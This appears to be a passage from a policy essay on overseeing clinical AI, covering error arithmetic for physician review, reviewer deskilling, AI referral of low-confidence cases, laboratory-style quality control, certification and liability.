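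Suppose a doctor reviews every output, corrects half of the AI's mistakes, and wrongly overrules 1 per cent of its correct answers. If the AI's error rate is *e*, the final error rate is 0.5*e* + 0.01(1 − *e*).

| Error rate of AI alone | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.05% |

The same doctor greatly improves the worst system but makes the best one ten times worse. Emanuel makes this point in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, using the example of an AI system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. To improve on that system, the doctor could wrongly overrule at most about one correct answer in 2,000.

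But the AI's mistakes and the doctor's may not be equally harmful. At an error rate of 1 per cent, review prevents 50 of the AI's mistakes in every 10,000 cases and adds 99 of the doctor's. Review would still be worthwhile if the AI's mistakes were at least twice as harmful on average, for example because the doctor's mistaken overrulings mostly led only to an unnecessary blood test.

The choice of cases to review also matters a great deal when a system is uneven. The imaginary blood-pressure system in the discussion of clinical licences got 1 per cent of doses wrong for most patients and 20 per cent for those with kidney disease, or 1.95 per cent overall. If the same doctor reviewed every dose, the rate would be 1.96 per cent, no better than without review. If the doctor reviewed only the kidney patients' doses, the rate would fall to 1.49 per cent with a twentieth of the work, but the hospital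 would have to know about the weakness first.

In June the AMA adopted policies that call physician oversight essential whenever AI is used in patient care. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* quotes the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, as saying that "physicians have to be in the loop". Whyte doubts that performing a diagnostic task amounts to practising medicine. But the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) gives doctors a role in defining where human oversight remains essential, which would allow them to review only some kinds of decision.

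Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs a virtual primary care company, Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The AMA represents doctors, who could lose work to autonomous systems.

Robert Wachter, who wrote a licensing proposal with Emanuel in April, takes a position between them. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), he accepts that AI will often outperform doctors once someone has gathered the relevant facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. But patients often don't know which facts matter, as the study by Bean and colleagues suggests, and Wachter expects them to keep valuing much else that doctors do.

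Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the volunteers in that study were relaying symptoms from a script. They argue that a person who really had the worst headache of their life would say so, rather than call it a bad headache. This is a reasonable criticism, though it doesn't show that real patients would mention everything a model needs. Emanuel and Baker-Butler prefer a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real online visits, in which an AI system questioned the patients and recommended treatment before a doctor saw them. Assessors rated the AI's recommendations above the doctors', even though the doctors could see what the AI had recommended.

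That study is weaker evidence against review than they suggest. The researchers did not know whether the doctors had looked at the AI's recommendations, so the study can't show that doctors read good advice and made it worse. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the assessors also knew which recommendations came from the AI.

Most of the other evidence comes from simulated cases, as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* adds that doing a task better does not necessarily make patients healthier. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI system improved doctors' records of diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed just as often as without it.

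The *JAMA* essay is right that requiring a doctor to approve everything could harm patients, and the experiments support this. But they compare average results, so they are weak evidence about the rare patient for whom the system is badly wrong. A hospital could reasonably stop reviewing a kind of decision once the AI had proved better at it alone, including for the groups of patients where a weakness is most likely to show. Until then, it could send disagreements between the doctor and the AI to a second doctor, which could reduce the harm done when the first doctor wrongly overrules the AI.

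### When supervisors stop doing the work

A reviewer's skill may also decline. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

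The study was not randomised, and changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. But the doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the periods compared were only a few months apart. Doctors who learn with AI from the start may never acquire the skill that these doctors seem to have partly lost.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that better AI can weaken oversight. A lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI gets less practice at drafting and may stop noticing when a clause is missing. People also tend to trust a system that is usually right. The article cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots missed about 55 per cent of a system's errors, although the information they needed was in front of them.

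In the blood-pressure example, suppose that the doctor, through loss of practice, corrected only a quarter of the AI's mistakes instead of half. Reviewing the kidney patients would then lower the overall error rate only to 1.74 per cent, instead of 1.49 per cent. Nobody would notice the decline, because the doctor would approve more outputs, just as they would if the AI system had improved.

Both sides of the medical dispute expect doctors' skills to decline, but they draw opposite conclusions. Emanuel and colleagues argue for relying less on doctors' review of AI because the gap between doctors and AI will widen. The AMA wants medical education to preserve the independent expertise that supervision requires. Emanuel also accepts that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during a power cut or cyberattack, so some doctors will have to maintain those skills in either case.

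Pilots keep their skills by regularly flying without the autopilot, and the World Economic Forum article recommends similar practice for professionals. Doctors could treat some patients without AI, but if the AI is better, those patients would get worse care. Practicing on stored or invented cases avoids that problem and also lets a hospital measure whether its reviewers are losing skill.

### Letting the system refer cases

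A system that makes no recommendation when its confidence is low would need less supervision. In the study of 461 online visits, the AI gave a recommendation only when its estimated confidence was high enough. According to Sensible Medicine, it gave none in 21 per cent of cases, even though the study covered mostly simple respiratory and urinary complaints. In the visits where it did give one, the assessors considered 2.8 per cent of the AI's recommendations potentially harmful, compared with 4.6 per cent of the doctors'.

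A hospital can't tell how much an AI system reduces its error rate by referring cases to doctors unless it knows how the system would have answered those cases. Suppose a system would get 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. If it referred 210 of them at random, its error rate on the rest would still be about 5 per cent. If 35 of the 50 mistakes were among those 210, it would get only 15 of the remaining 790 wrong, or 1.9 per cent. To find out which is closer, the hospital can have the system answer the referred cases too, hide those answers from the doctors, and later compare them with the doctors' decisions.

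Utah's first results give a rough idea of how well one system refers requests that need a doctor. For every 100 renewal requests, Doctronic's software made about 19 referrals that the doctors considered sensible and recommended about 6 renewals that the doctors did not accept unchanged. The software therefore referred about three quarters of the requests in which a doctor saw a reason to step in.

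This approach works least well for weaknesses that don't lower the system's confidence. If the blood-pressure system were as confident about its doses for kidney patients as for everyone else, it would refer them no more often than other patients, and its low overall error rate would hide the fault. An examiner should ask for separate error rates on accepted cases for each important group of patients. Fixed rules can supplement the system's own referrals, for example by sending everyone with poor kidney function to a doctor.

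Referral also keeps doctors in practice, but only on cases that are difficult for the system, whereas trainees normally start with easy ones. It also requires an available doctor, so a rural clinic without one can't simply hand over a fifth of its visits.

### Quality control on the laboratory model

Hospitals already manage machines whose output few doctors could check by eye. A doctor who reads a potassium result of 6.2 can't tell whether the analyser is faulty, and relies on the laboratory to have checked it. In the United States, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 govern these checks.

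Before a laboratory uses an approved test on patients, it must show that the test performs there as the manufacturer claims. It then runs control samples of known value, typically one low and one high on each day of testing. If a control falls outside its limits, the laboratory holds back patients' results until it finds the cause. For many tests, an outside programme also sends samples of undisclosed value several times a year. Staff must treat these like any patient's sample, and can't send them to another laboratory for a second opinion.

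Most of this would suit an AI system. A hospital could validate the system on its own patients before use, test it every day on stored cases with agreed answers, and have an outside body send secret cases. Suppose the hospital runs 200 stored cases a day and the system normally gets 1 per cent of them wrong at random. If staff investigate whenever six or more are wrong in a day, they will have about six false alarms a year. If an unannounced update raised the error rate to 5 per cent, they would have about a 94 per cent chance of noticing on the first day.

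Two control samples are enough for a potassium analyser because its errors change smoothly, for reasons chemists understand. If it measures low and high concentrations correctly, it will almost certainly measure those in between correctly. With a language model, two cases would show almost nothing about the rest, so the hospital needs many controls, chosen to cover dangerous combinations of diseases and drugs.

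The hospital would still have to sample real records, because even a large set of controls can't cover weaknesses that nobody has thought of. The AMA already wants some of this for the AI tools that insurers use to review claims for treatment. It calls for regular audits, with extra ones after significant changes to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines.

### Certifying the person and the system together

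The laboratory model tests the machine, but a doctor using the machine may do better or worse than the machine alone. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, observes that institutions have long treated competent-looking work as a sign of competence, and that AI makes this sign unreliable. A licence is also harder to interpret when a model has produced much of what the licensed person signs. Lovén suggests that examiners could certify a particular way of working with AI instead of the whole practitioner, as a pilot's type rating covers one design of aircraft.

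The essay is a short opinion piece and doesn't explain how such an examination would work. Examiners could measure what share of the AI's mistakes the doctor corrects and what share of its correct answers the doctor overrules, which together determine whether review helps. To measure the first, they could plant wrong recommendations among the real ones, count how many the doctor caught, and stop the rest from reaching patients. For the second, they could have independent specialists judge a sample of the doctor's overrulings.

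Planted mistakes have to be rare, because a doctor who expects one in every ten cases will look harder than usual. Two a week would give about 100 in a year. If a doctor caught half of them, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, which is precise enough to identify a doctor who approves almost everything. A hospital could get an answer sooner by pooling results from several doctors who do the same job.

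Such a certificate would cover only one version of the system, one interface, one kind of work and a maximum workload. If the hospital doubled the number of cases per hour, the measurements would no longer apply. Changing the model would also require new measurements, since reviewers who knew the old system's faults might not recognise the new one's. Repeating the measurements could become expensive, so workflow certification seems most suitable for high-risk work that many clinics do in the same way.

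American regulators may be moving towards examining AI systems without the people who review their output. Axios reports that in August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI devices somewhat as examiners assess doctors. Such an examination would suit autonomous systems, but it would leave out the human reviewer that an assisted system depends on.

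### Who pays when the arrangement fails?

In an ordinary negligence claim, an injured patient usually has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. This is difficult when the AI system has a hidden weak spot, because the doctor may have checked the recommendation as carefully as most doctors would, and the developer may have run every customary test. Under strict liability, the patient still has to show that the system's mistake caused the injury but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

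Lovén suggests a credential that would make its holder strictly liable for the AI outputs they sign. Somebody would then answer for every signed output, but the liability would fall on a person who can do little about most of the errors. If a system is wrong 1 per cent of the time and a doctor catches half of its mistakes, a doctor who signs 50 outputs a day will sign a wrong one about every four working days. Most of these would do no harm, but a sensible doctor would still either refuse to use the system or overrule it whenever in doubt, and overruling it too often can make care worse.

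The AMA has been campaigning to move liability away from doctors. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November it called for federal and state laws to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. A hospital, insurer or technology vendor that required doctors to use the product would be responsible for harmful errors. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

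Doctors should not be liable for faults they could not have found. But a law that protected a doctor who approved an obviously dangerous dose would remove one of the few incentives to read the recommendation. The effect of legal protection therefore depends largely on whether using a product "as intended" includes checking its output properly, and on whether the employer allows time for that.

An earlier AMA framework divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, in which a customer agrees to cover the vendor's losses. Such clauses can undo the effect of a liability law. If a court orders a developer to pay but the contract lets it recover the money from the clinic, the developer has little financial reason to look for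 weak spots.

Strict liability works best when it falls on whoever can find and remove the fault. For a weakness in the model, that is normally the developer. A hospital has more control over local settings, staffing and the decision to accept an update. Under strict liability, a developer that discovered dosing errors in kidney patients would have a reason to warn its customers at once or exclude those patients until it had fixed the problem. But it might also exclude patients whom the system treats well if they tend to bring expensive claims.

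This incentive weakens if patients don't file claims. Someone who has a stroke after months on too low a dose may never suspect the software. If one injured patient in ten brings a successful claim, the developer pays for roughly a tenth of the harm. Unless clinics keep records of the system's recommendations and tell patients about mistakes they discover, strict liability would mainly cover the most obvious failures.

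Compulsory insurance addresses the risk that a company can't pay what it owes. Insurers can cover doctors fairly cheaply because the number of claims changes little from year to year, but a fault in a widely used model would bring all the claims at once. If a fault caused 50,000 wrong doses and a tenth led to injuries costing $100,000 each, the bill would be $500 million. A developer with $50 million of cover and few other assets would leave most of the injured patients unpaid. The legal minimum for cover would have to reflect how many patients use the system, and the largest risks might need a fund shared by the whole industry.

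These questions are still mostly unsettled for care without a supervising doctor. According to the medical reference service epocrates, regulation and liability are still based on human supervision, and payment systems have no category for treatment without a clinician. A company that sells such treatment could start by accepting liability in its contracts and buying insurance against it. Its insurer would then have good reason to ask for results by type of patient before setting a price.
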